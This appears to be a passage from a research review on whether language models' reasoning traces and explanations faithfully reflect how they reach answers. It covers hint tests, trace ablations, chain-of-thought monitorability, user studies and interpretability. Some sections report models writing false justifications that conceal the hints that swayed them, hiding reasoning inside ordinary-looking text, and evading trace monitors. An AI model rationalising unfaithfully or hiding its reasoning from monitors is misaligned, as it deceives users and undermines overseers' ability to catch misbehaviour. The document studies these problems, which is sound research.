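Anthropic ran this test on two reasoning models in April 2025. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek-R1 39%, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian news report. The researchers also rewarded models in training for wrong answers that followed the hints. These models often wrote false justifications for the answers and, according to Young, mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

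Reasoning models still do better than their predecessors. Chua and Evans (2025) found in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* that DeepSeek-R1 described the influence of a cue 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. The two studies give quite different figures for DeepSeek-R1, so a disclosure rate depends on the set of hints as well as the model.

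Young's own study covers 12 reasoning models whose weights are public. Each answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and with each of six kinds of hint, for 41,832 answers in all. Hints changed 10,276 of them. Disclosure rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. Rates also varied by kind of hint, averaging 53.9% for hints that invited the model to agree with someone's opinion.

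These rates depend on the grader. When Young graded the same 10,276 cases in three ways, the overall rate varied by 12.9 percentage points, and on the opinion hints some graders agreed with each other hardly more often than they would by chance. A gap of a few points between two models therefore means little, but the gap between 40% and 90% is too wide for grading alone to explain.

A simple keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress it. A more ordinary explanation is that final answers are short, while in a long trace a model may repeat the professor's opinion as part of the question without admitting that it was influenced. Either way, a user who sees only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

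To avoid the objection that planted hints are artificial, *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) used ordinary questions and looked for contradictions. For example, a model might answer "yes" when asked whether silver conducts heat better than copper, and "yes" again when asked whether copper conducts heat better than silver, with a different argument each time. The arguments then look like justifications for saying yes. Reasoning models were generally more faithful on these questions too, but not completely faithful.

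### Altering the trace

Also in 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut reasoning traces short, inserted mistakes, paraphrased them or replaced them with filler, and checked whether the answer changed. The effect varied widely between tasks. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) reports that models still reached the right answer from a damaged trace on some tasks.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) uses a simple version of the test that replaces the whole trace with three dots. In the metals example, the professor's hint stays in the prompt, but the dots replace the passage about pans. The trace passes if the model's answer changes and fails if the model still answers copper, because then the trace made no difference.

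Neither result settles whether the trace is faithful. If a model reached its answer at once and then correctly described how it did so, deleting the description would change nothing. And if the trace ended with "so the answer is copper", the model might have copied the answer from that line. Inserting a mistake into an early step is more informative, because a model that uses its steps should carry the mistake into its answer.

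In another test, researchers train the model to forget one step of its trace, then ask the question again without a trace. If the answer changes, the model was relying on the content of that step, whether or not it wrote the step down. They can use this test only where the model gives the same answer with and without a trace.

Zaman and Srivastava applied all three tests to three small models. The hint test labelled at least 80% of the switched answers unfaithful. More than 20% of the traces that failed the hint test passed the three-dots test in many settings, and 60% did in one. At least half of the failed traces from Llama-3.2-3B that the forgetting test could evaluate passed it. Gemma-3-4B did better on the three-dots test and worse on the forgetting test. So the tests give conflicting results for language models' accounts, much as deletion and insertion do for saliency maps.

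### Changing a concept in the question

The hint test checks for a single planted influence, whereas *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) measures the influence of everything the question mentions. In its opening example, GPT-3.5 chose between two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. Over 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. Its explanations often cited the applicants' skills and ages but never their gender. When the researchers swapped only the genders, the model chose the older applicant, now a woman, 70% of the time.

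The full method works as follows:

1. A second language model lists the concepts in a question, such as age, gender and skills.
2. It rewrites the question with one concept changed or removed.
3. The researchers collect 50 answers to each version and measure how far the answers shift.
4. They count how often the model's explanations imply that the concept mattered.
5. They correlate the measured effects with these counts. A score of 1 means that the explanations cite concepts in proportion to their influence.

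The effect of a concept is

effect = average over the changes of D(answers to the changed question ‖ answers to the original)

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale. The low-income man was asking for help with the measurements, and the rich man was double-checking the oven. The question was which of them is generally incompetent. GPT-4o produced these results:

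| Concept | Measured effect | Explanations citing it |
|---|---|---|
| What the men were doing | 0.03 | 100% |
| The event they had signed up for | 0.03 | 0% |
| Their wealth | 0.64 | 0% |

The correlation between the two columns is −0.50. Matton and colleagues report −0.34 because their estimate for each question also draws on the other questions, which makes the estimates less erratic. The plausible range is still wide, from −0.92 to 0.28.

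GPT-4o almost always answered that the question could not be decided, citing the ambiguity of the two men's actions. But when Matton and colleagues removed the information about wealth, which left the actions just as ambiguous, it often chose the man asking for help. They attribute the caution to safety training, which teaches models to avoid potentially harmful judgements, so the explanation left out a reason that many people would approve of.

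The table below gives the average scores for 30 questions about social bias and 30 medical exam questions.

| Model | Social bias | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.34 |

The oldest model has the highest scores, but each score is uncertain by about 0.3 in either direction, which is too much to rank the models. The patterns behind the scores are more useful. GPT-3.5's explanations more often concealed social bias, and GPT-4o's more often concealed the effect of safety training. On a medical question about a young woman who had collapsed, Claude's explanations always cited her vital signs, which had an effect of only 0.07 on its answers, but never her mental state on arrival, which had the largest effect (0.32).

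The score measures whether an explanation cites a concept, but not what the explanation says about that concept. An explanation that presented an applicant's age as a strength when it had counted against them would get full credit. The models also wrote their reasoning before answering, so the results apply more to reasoning traces than to explanations users request afterwards. All three models date from 2024 or earlier.

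The nursing question can also be used to test readers' predictions. Someone who has read that the younger applicant won because of her problem-solving skills will expect the same applicant to win after the genders are swapped, but that prediction would be right only 30% of the time. This is counterfactual simulation applied to a model's own account, and Matton and colleagues cite Chen and colleagues (2024) as having used it. Researchers don't have to decide in advance what an explanation should mention, but they find only the omissions they think to look for, and the same explanation might have passed if they had never swapped the genders.

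### Is an omission unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava argue that the hint test does not distinguish unfaithful explanations from incomplete ones. A language model performs a vast number of operations at once, and any readable account has to leave out most of them. Miller's survey found that people's explanations are selective too. A trace about copper pans may accurately report part of what led to the answer even if it does not mention the professor.

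They offer two kinds of evidence. For the first, they generated 128 traces per question and calculated the chance that at least one of k traces mentioned the hint:

chance = 1 − (ways to choose k traces that all omit the hint) / (ways to choose any k traces)

They used only traces that led to the hinted answer. Gemma-3-4B's chance of disclosing the professor's hint rose to almost 90% at k = 16. They conclude that the model can disclose the hint and that a single trace often leaves it out for lack of room.

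This evidence is weak, because the chance that at least one of k traces mentions the hint rises with k for any model that ever mentions it. At 13% per trace, the chance for 16 traces would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶ = 89%, but a user normally reads only one. Zaman and Srivastava reply that the chance hardly rose when they hid the hint in metadata or marked the answer with black squares, so the measure does distinguish between cases. But a lower rate per trace would have the same effect, since at 0.5% the chance for 16 traces would be only 8%. The idea that traces omit the hint for lack of room also fits badly with Anthropic's 2025 study, in which the traces that omitted it were longer than those that disclosed it.

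Their other evidence is better. It separates the hint's direct effect on the answer from the effect that passes through the trace. Some invented numbers for the metals question show how:

| Prompt | Trace | Probability of "copper" |
|---|---|---|
| No hint | Written without the hint | 10% |
| Hint | Written without the hint | 30% |
| No hint | Written with the hint | 60% |

The direct effect is 30 − 10 = 20 percentage points, and the effect through the trace is 60 − 10 = 50 points. In the real experiments with the professor's hint, the effect through the trace was above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, even when the trace did not mention the hint. The traces therefore helped determine the models' answers.

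However, a persuasive rationalisation would produce the same result. A passage praising copper makes the model more likely to answer "copper", whatever prompted it to write the passage. The experiment shows that the trace helped to cause the answer, but readers still cannot tell from the trace why it favoured copper.

How much an omission matters depends on what the reader wants to know. A student can check the argument for copper without knowing about the professor. But an auditor who wants to know whether a lender's model penalises age needs the kind of fact these traces leave out, and cannot assume the model ignores age just because a trace doesn't mention it. Readers are also unlikely to notice omissions themselves, since only 39% did in an experiment in *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025). Zaman and Srivastava themselves accept that the hint test is useful for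 measuring what models report.

Exame also points out that inventing a reason is a different fault from omitting one. If the model wrote that it had chosen copper because copper conducts heat better than silver, its account would contain a false claim as well as an omission. Tests would be more informative if they counted the two separately. They also need better graders. Zaman and Srivastava's automated grader detected only 31% of the disclosures they found by hand. Their results still held, however, when they repeated the other tests on traces that contained none of the hint's words.

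### When the model needs the trace

Some tasks take more steps than a model can complete internally before it produces its next word. For these tasks, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, so the trace must contain at least some of the real working. By this argument, hint tests examine traces where they are least dependable, because following a professor's suggestion requires no working.

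Suppose a language model has to add up 200 transactions on a loan applicant's bank statement. If it can't do this internally, it has to write subtotals, and changing a subtotal will change the total. But if the model also marks the applicant down for their age, it can do so without writing that step. Its written reasoning could then be reliable about the applicant's debts but omit the age discrimination.

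Developers hope to use traces to catch misbehaving AI systems, and a trace does not have to be a complete account of the model's reasoning to serve this purpose. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from several companies and institutes, recommends reading traces for signs that a model intends to misbehave, but warns that this method misses some cases and may stop working. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors with access to the traces did better than those that saw only the models' actions, and that longer traces were usually more informative.

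Seeing a model's full traces does not always help a monitor. Exame describes a simulated security test in which GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of violations committed by another model, GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full traces. The published account gives neither the number of records nor the reason it missed more with the traces, so the test is grounds for caution but does not establish a general pattern. Text that a model needs can also be unreadable to anyone else. Young cites work by Roger and Greenblatt showing that models can hide reasoning inside ordinary-looking text.

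The argument from necessity also weakens as models improve. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, studies how well models solve problems without writing any reasoning and how well they can control what their traces contain. Both abilities should make traces less informative. Models that predicted text better before fine-tuning were also better at solving problems without a trace, and some changes to the network's design also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control over the trace. OpenAI concludes that traces will become less useful for monitoring as models become more intelligent.

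In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence for the link between predicting text and solving problems without visible reasoning, and asks all the leading developers to publish their figures. The UK AI Security Institute likewise reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems this way.

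The evidence about control is less clear. In an earlier study, OpenAI found that models' control over their traces fell with more training of this later kind, so the effect may depend on how the training is done. Both properties are also indirect measures. A model that doesn't need a trace may still write an honest one, and the Russian business magazine Инк reports that in some of OpenAI's tests, models with more control were no better at evading a monitor.

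Developers may be able to train models to write more informative traces. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a method that rewards a model when its trace carries more information about its own output. The method doesn't involve a monitor, so the model gets no practice at fooling one. It improved monitoring for all three models tested, whose traces researchers had deliberately made less informative. But a trace can reveal what the answer will be without revealing what caused it. For example, the trace "Manufacturers use copper in pans, so the answer is copper" is enough to predict the model's answer perfectly, but it doesn't mention the professor.

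## What language models' explanations do to users' judgement

Someone who asks a model which metal conducts heat best cares more about whether "copper" is right than about whether a professor's hint produced it. An unfaithful explanation could still help them judge the answer if it gave them something to check. Recent experiments therefore set aside how the model reached its answer and measure how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. An explanation improves judgement if it widens the gap between these two rates, but only makes the model more persuasive if it raises them equally.

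### Explanations, sources and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer questions such as whether Paris has hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo. Participants became suspicious when a response contradicted itself, and they looked for sources to confirm its details.

The team then gave 308 people difficult factual questions with responses from a fictitious model called Theta. They had prepared the responses with real chatbots so they could control whether the answer was right, whether it was explained, and whether the response included clickable sources. An explanation meant the supporting details chatbots normally give, whether or not they reflected how the model had reached its answer.

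Explanations made people rely more on Theta's answers, both right and wrong. Sources increased reliance on right answers by less, and reduced reliance on wrong ones. Both made people more confident and less likely to ask a follow-up question. Asking fewer follow-up questions is a drawback, because they are one way to discover a mistake.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions. An invented example is "Paris has hosted the Games three times and Tokyo twice, so Tokyo has hosted them more often." People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation was contradictory than when it was consistent or absent. A contradiction is a convenient warning because readers can notice it without outside knowledge. But the researchers used contradictions that had arisen naturally, and there were only three, so the result may partly reflect the particular questions. Readers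 will also get this warning less often from models that write more coherently, even when those models are wrong.

### Exam problems that people could not check

Kim and colleagues compared answers with and without an explanation, but chatbots show users several kinds of explanation. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared four kinds, using mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's most selective engineering colleges. The participants were high-school graduates who knew enough to follow an explanation but, in most cases, not enough to solve the problem.

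Each participant saw eight problems with answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong. They judged whether each answer was correct and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five groups, which saw:

- **Answer only:** no explanation.
- **Reasoning trace:** the full text that R1 had written before its answer.
- **Summary:** a shorter version of the trace by another model, similar to what commercial chatbots show.
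- **One-sided explanation:** an argument that the answer was right, which a different DeepSeek model wrote afterwards.
- **Two-sided explanation:** arguments by that second model both for and against the answer.

The paper reports each group's accuracy and its recall, which is the share of right answers that people accepted. Because half the answers were wrong, accuracy is the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. It follows that

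wrong answers accepted = 1 + right answers accepted − 2 × accuracy

For the reasoning trace, this gives 1 + 0.76 − 2 × 0.604 = 0.55. The paper also reports this rate directly, but its figures differ slightly, so the table shows both.

| Shown to participants | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted (calculated) | Wrong answers accepted (reported) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.9% | 53.3% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
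| Reasoning trace | 76.0% | 55.2% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary | 64.6% | 52.2% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| One-sided explanation | 75.0% | 58.4% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues' figures do not support their conclusion that traces persuade people without informing them. With traces, acceptance of right answers rose from 61% to 76%, while acceptance of wrong answers hardly changed. If traces only persuaded people, both would have risen. The gap between the two rates grew from 8 percentage points to 21, exactly as much as with two-sided explanations, which the paper concludes are the only kind that helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. The paper also concludes that one-sided explanations persuade without informing. The figures fit that claim better, since these explanations raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 5 points,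 but they raised acceptance of right answers by 14.

The paper's measure of "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong, is consistent with this. It was highest in the group with no explanation (47.3%) and lower for traces (41.9%) and two-sided explanations (40.9%). The paper's introduction nevertheless states that traces and one-sided explanations increased false trust.

All these differences are uncertain because each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers. Chance alone could produce a difference of up to 14 points between two groups, so the drop from 53% to 47% with two-sided explanations may not reflect a real effect. It is clearer that people were bad at this task whatever they saw, since the best groups were right 60% of the time and random guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

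Participants in the study also said whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They agreed that it did for 83% of the one-sided explanations but only 56.5% of the traces. The one-sided explanations came from a model that had played no part in reaching the answer, so these ratings reflect plausibility rather than faithfulness.

People judged answers better when they found the trace unhelpful. When they found it helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. One possible reason is that R1's traces were more muddled on problems it had difficulty solving. Readers who couldn't check the mathematics might still have noticed this, which would explain how traces could inform people as well as persuade them.

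### Arguments on both sides

Palod and colleagues compare two-sided explanations to peer review, in which a reviewer lists a paper's strengths and weaknesses and an editor decides. The explanations worked as intended in one respect. People accepted 57% of answers with them, the same share as with no explanation, but more of the answers they accepted were right.

How useful this is depends on how often the AI is wrong. In the experiment it was wrong half the time, and two-sided explanations and traces led to the same accuracy. Suppose the AI were right 90% of the time and people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before. Their accuracy would be

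two-sided: 0.9 × 0.677 + 0.1 × 0.531 = 66%

trace: 0.9 × 0.760 + 0.1 × 0.448 = 73%

If the model were usually right, the arguments against each answer would mostly lead people to reject right answers. People might accept more answers once they noticed how often the model was right, but the calculation shows why a result from an AI that is wrong half the time does not transfer directly to a reliable one. Two-sided explanations could still be worthwhile where accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

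Bansal and colleagues' experiment is also a reason for caution, because arguments for both possible answers did not make people significantly more accurate there.

### Finding mistakes in the reasoning

A user who can find the mistake in a model's reasoning has a good reason to doubt its answer. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, tested which format of reasoning makes mistakes easiest to find. They had GPT-5 solve arithmetic, factual and logic problems using six reasoning formats and kept 27 problems for which every format led to the right answer. Then they planted a single mistake, a wrong calculation or a false premise, in some of the reasoning traces for nine of these problems.

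The 50 participants, recruited in university classes, each checked six traces for one problem, one in each format. Only some of the traces contained a mistake. A false alarm means that a participant reported a mistake in a correct trace.

| Format | Preferred overall | Located the planted mistake | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 60.0% | 12.5% |
| Plain step-by-step trace | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
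| Majority answer from several traces | 0% | 73.2% | 12.5% |
| Plan first, then solution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| Problem split into smaller problems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| General template applied to the problem | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |

Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer planned and decomposed formats but find mistakes better in plain traces. This is clearest for the planned format, which was the most popular but helped people locate only 57% of the mistakes. The decomposed format was no more popular than the plain one, and people found almost as many mistakes with it. They also raised more false alarms with the decomposed format, but the reported percentages probably represent only about five in 24 correct traces, compared with two in 26 for the plain format.

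When the researchers asked which format was best for particular purposes, participants put the plain format first for following the steps and for detecting errors. A general question about preference would not have revealed these strengths.

These traces were also short, averaging about four steps. A reasoning model's raw trace can be far longer, so the success of plain traces here does not show that users could find a mistake in a trace that long.

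### Missing steps and confident wording

Lim and colleagues tested only mistakes that were present in the text. Park and colleagues also tested missing steps, in the experiment mentioned earlier where most readers failed to notice omissions. They showed each of 800 people a model's moral judgement about a picture and a described situation, together with the model's reasoning trace. People reported an error in 69% of the traces with a contradiction, 66% of those with an invented detail and 15.5% of those with no flaws.

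The high rate for contradictions agrees with Kim and colleagues' result. But when the team examined the reasoning of six models, omissions were the most common flaw, affecting roughly 56% to 68% of traces. Readers are therefore best at noticing the kinds of mistake these models made less often. People who missed a flaw trusted the system about as much as people who saw flawless reasoning.

The team tested the effect of tone by rewording the same reasoning with hedges such as "might" and "perhaps", or with confident words such as "definitely" and "obvious". People reported an error in 50.4% of hedged traces, 47.0% of those with the original wording and 40.5% of confident ones. Agreement with the verdict and trust in the system hardly changed, so a trust questionnaire would not have detected the effect of confident wording.

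The percentages for tone appear to include flawless traces, since they are all well below the average detection rate across the three kinds of flaw, which was about 58%. If so, part of the drop with confident wording could be a drop in false alarms, which would be an improvement. But the effect was largest for omissions, so confident wording probably also hid some real flaws.

### Citations as explanations

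Unlike other explanations, a citation directs the user to evidence outside the model's text. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, sources were the only addition that both increased reliance on right answers and reduced it on wrong ones. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, point out that participants opened the sources only 22% to 28% of the time, and suggest that the sources may have helped mainly by looking credible. This could explain why people relied more on right answers, but it doesn't explain as easily why they relied less on wrong ones. That effect may have come from the minority who opened the sources. The sources were also accurate, because Kim and colleagues had vetted them. A model could gain the same credibility undeservedly by citing a respectable page that doesn't support its claim.

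Warren and colleagues put the evidence next to the AI's answer, so users didn't have to follow links. In their experiment, 208 people saw claims from fact-checking websites, the AI's verdict on each and two evidence documents they could open. They then decided whether to use the verdict or do more research. Participants named the evidence as the most useful source of information, both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. When the AI also gave a written explanation, they used the evidence less, although they returned to it when the explanation seemed inadequate. An explanation can therefore draw users' attention away from the evidence they could use to check the answer.

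In early trials of this study, people often read the evidence and ignored the AI. The researchers then limited people to five minutes per claim and asked them whether to use the AI's verdict, rather than whether the claim was true. The early trials suggest that people may not need the explanation when they have the evidence and enough time.

Citations can also point to the steps of an analysis. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026), a chatbot made claims about visitors to an online shop, such as the share who abandoned their purchases. One group of participants saw the calculation behind each claim, another saw the code, and a third saw only the claims. In the second of two experiments, each with 90 people, four of the ten claims were wrong. Participants rated the accuracy of each claim from −3 to +3.

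| Shown with the claim | Correct claims | Wrong claims |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.11 | 1.63 |
| Programming code and its output | 2.40 | 0.03 |
| Citation to the calculation | 2.79 | −2.17 |

The result for citations is less impressive than it looks, because the system also marked the wrong claims in red, so people did not have to find the mistakes themselves. The result for code is better evidence that seeing the analysis helps. Nothing marked the mistakes in the code, and about half the people in that group were beginners or had never programmed, but their ratings still moved in the right direction for both kinds of claim. The output probably helped, since one wrong claim, for instance, was that there were over 2,000 times as many visits from the United States as from Colombia, when the analysis gave 1,844. The experiment measured only ratings, so it does not show whether people would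 have made better decisions.

Doubting a text does not always lead people to correct it. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that splits a model's answer and its source papers into separate claims. It shows which claims in the answer lack support and which claims from the papers are missing from the answer, an omission readers tend to overlook. When 26 researchers edited text by a language model, they trusted the model less with this tool than with ordinary citations, but they did not change the text more. They were short of time, and the extra information cluttered the screen. The study also measured reliance crudely, by how much of the text people changed, so someone who corrected the one false sentence in a good paragraph would seem to have relied heavily on the model.

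### Law-school questions, visual puzzles and used cars

The most favourable result for written explanations comes from Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They gave 80 university students ten logic questions from the American law-school admission test, along with ChatGPT-5's answers, six of which were correct. One group of 20 students saw only the answers. The other three groups, also of 20, each saw one addition, which was ChatGPT-5's explanation, a human expert's explanation, or the probability that ChatGPT-5 gave to each option.

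| Shown with the AI's answer | Followed the AI when it was right | Chose the right answer when the AI was wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

ChatGPT-5's explanations made students more likely to follow good advice and to recover from bad advice. Persuasion alone cannot explain both effects, because it would have made recovery less likely. Students who saw these explanations were more accurate than the AI, which scored 60%. However, no group answered the questions without the AI, so the study does not show whether students did better with its help than they would have alone.

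The groups were small and the students answered only ten questions. In each group, 20 students faced four wrong answers each, so recoveries rose from 22 to 38 out of 80 opportunities. That is probably more than chance, but another study should repeat it before anyone relies on it. The probabilities were of little use because ChatGPT-5 often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer. In Bansal and colleagues' study of beer reviews, by contrast, the AI's confidence score was a good guide to its mistakes.

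Cohen and colleagues did not find the same benefit with visual puzzles, in which people work out the missing picture in a pattern. In a study of 100 students, written explanations from Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not make people significantly more accurate than the AI's answer alone. People who saw the explanations recovered from only 16% of the AI's mistakes, although recovery did not differ significantly between groups. In a smaller study, 27 students answered each puzzle three times. Their accuracy rose from 37% to 50% when they saw the AI's answer. After an explanation, it was 49%, but the explanation made them more confident.

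Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, found a more modest benefit. In their study, 240 people judged whether used-car prices were reasonable, with advice from GPT-5.1 that was correct 75% of the time. With explanations, people followed correct advice 74.6% of the time instead of 69.9%. They rejected wrong advice 37.7% of the time instead of 40.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. Overall accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points, but people would have done better by following every recommendation.

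The same experiment tested another way of showing the AI's workings. Along with the overall advice, some participants saw one assessment based on the car's photographs and another based on its specifications. They followed right advice more often, but they also rejected wrong advice less often (35.8% instead of 41.9%). When the two assessments agreed, people treated this as a sign that the advice was right, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right equally often whether the assessments agreed or not. When the assessments disagreed, seeing them made no difference to people's decisions.

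### Why the results differ

The AI was wrong on 50% of the exam problems, 40% of the law-school questions and 25% of the cars. These error rates affect how much persuasion helps or harms overall accuracy, but they do not directly determine whether an explanation helps people recognise wrong answers. One-sided explanations showed no sign of helping them do this when half the answers were wrong, and neither did the explanations for cars when a quarter were. The difference in recovery must therefore have some other cause.

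Checkability is a better candidate, as the verifiability thesis would predict. A law-school question contains everything needed to answer it, so a student can check the explanation against the text. An explanation of a car's price can mention mileage and scratches, but a buyer cannot tell from these whether the price matches the market. Checkability also depends on the reader. The exam problems too contained all the necessary information, but most participants lacked the knowledge to use it. An engineering student might have benefited much more from the same explanations.

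The visual puzzles may be consistent with this account, even though everything needed to check the answer was on the screen. People had to match a description in words to shapes in a picture, which takes effort. In the maze experiments described earlier, a highlighted path reduced overreliance in difficult mazes, but written directions for the same path did not. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also had trouble counting the shapes in some puzzles, so its explanations may have been worse.

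Checkability cannot explain why ChatGPT-5's explanations helped students more than the experts' did on the same questions, but what the explanations covered might. The researchers had asked ChatGPT-5 to describe every answer option and how it related to the argument, and they showed students its unedited replies, so students could see the case for options the AI had not chosen. The explanations for the car prices gave reasons only for the AI's advice. A difference in coverage would also fit the finding that people accepted fewer wrong answers when explanations were two-sided. It would perhaps fit the results for traces too, since a raw trace can include doubts and abandoned attempts that a polished explanation leaves out.

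Payment may also have played a part. Cohen and colleagues paid students for each correct answer, which gave them a reason to check the AI's work, while Mishra and colleagues paid a fixed amount. But the exam study also paid for correct judgements, and its participants still accepted about half the wrong answers.

No experiment here varied these factors separately. Researchers could do so with the law-school questions by showing some people arguments for only the AI's answer and others arguments for every option, keeping the length and the model that writes them the same. Repeating this with an AI that is wrong 10% of the time and one that is wrong 50% of the time would show whether arguments for the alternatives still help when the AI is usually right.

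## Explanations of a model's internal parts

Arguments for every answer option can help a student choose well even if they don't describe how the model chose. But a developer who wants to repair the model has to look inside it to learn how it works. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of explainable AI that does this. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines it as studying the inner computations of neural networks and translating them into algorithms people can understand.

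These explanations are mainly for specialists. Researchers use them to find out what networks learn, developers to trace faults, and auditors to look for behaviour that a model's makers did not intend or disclose. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) separates explanations for lay audiences from explanations for theorists, and puts mechanistic interpretability in the second group. Someone refused a loan would have little use for a diagram of the lender's network, but might benefit if an auditor used it to find that the model penalises age.

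### Features and their descriptions

A neuron is a unit whose activity is a number that the network computes for each word it processes. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look for patterns of activity across neurons instead of trying to explain each neuron separately. They call a pattern a feature when it corresponds to something recognisable, such as legal language. (Earlier sections used "feature" to mean an input, such as income or debt.) A circuit is a set of connected features that together perform a task.

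Researchers often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a simple network trained on the activity of the model they are studying. It converts that activity into a much longer list of numbers, almost all of them zero, and then reconstructs the activity from the list. Because only a few numbers can be nonzero at a time, each tends to specialise, and each is a candidate feature. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) used an autoencoder with about 131,000 features, fewer than 60 of which were active at once.

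Nobody can study that many features by hand, so a language model describes them. Paulo and colleagues ran ten million words and word fragments through the model and recorded where each feature was active. They then showed a second model 40 short passages per feature, with the active words marked, and asked what the passages had in common. They estimated the cost at $200 for a million features. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used this approach earlier. OpenAI, where they worked, reported that GPT-4 described all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, but that its descriptions were worse than those people wrote.

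### Scoring a description automatically

Bills and colleagues also introduced a way to score the descriptions, called simulation:

1. Choose passages that the describing model has not seen.
2. Give a language model the description and the passages, but not the feature's real activity.
3. Ask it to predict how active the feature is at each word, for example from 1 to 10.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and the real activity.

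Suppose a feature's description is "words for refusing a request". For the five words of "The bank refused her loan", the language model predicts activity of 1, 1, 9, 1 and 1, and the real activity is 0, 0, 8, 0 and 2. The correlation is 0.97. If the description were "words about money", the model might predict 1, 8, 1, 1 and 9, and the correlation would be −0.25.

This is forward simulation, except that a language model takes the person's place and predicts one feature's activity rather than the whole network's output.

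Simulation takes a lot of compute because it needs a prediction for every word. Paulo and colleagues proposed tests that take less, two of which *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) also uses. In detection, the language model predicts only whether the feature is active somewhere in a passage. In fuzzing, some words in the passage are marked, and the model predicts whether the feature is active on those words. Guessing scores 0.5 on both tests.

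The two tests catch different mistakes. Suppose a feature is active on "bank" only when the word means the side of a river, but the description is just "the word 'bank'". Fuzzing gives a high score, because "bank" is the right word to mark in every passage about rivers. Detection gives a lower score, because the description also fits passages that use "bank" to mean a lender.

### What the scores can miss

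A description of a feature may fit only the passages that activate it most strongly. Suppose a feature is most active on loan refusals but also weakly active on declined invitations. A language model given only the strongest passages may describe it as "loan refusals", and a test on similar passages would seem to confirm that description. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions written from the strongest examples were often concise and accurate about those examples but failed to cover the rest. Descriptions written from examples at all levels of activity could instead be too broad to mean anything.

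Using human judges does not solve this if they see the same passages. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) describes perhaps the most common test, in which people look at the inputs that activate a neuron most and say whether the description fits them. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) objects that this measures only recall, the share of those inputs that the description covers, so the description "English text" would get a perfect score for almost any feature in an English-language model.

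A description can also predict a feature's activity perfectly even if the feature has no effect on what the model writes. To find out whether it has an effect, researchers have to change the model's internal activity. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates one way to do this, activation patching, with two prompts. A model completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". When the researchers replace its internal activity at one word and layer with the activity from the same place in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, it answers "Paris". The copied activity was therefore enough to change the answer.

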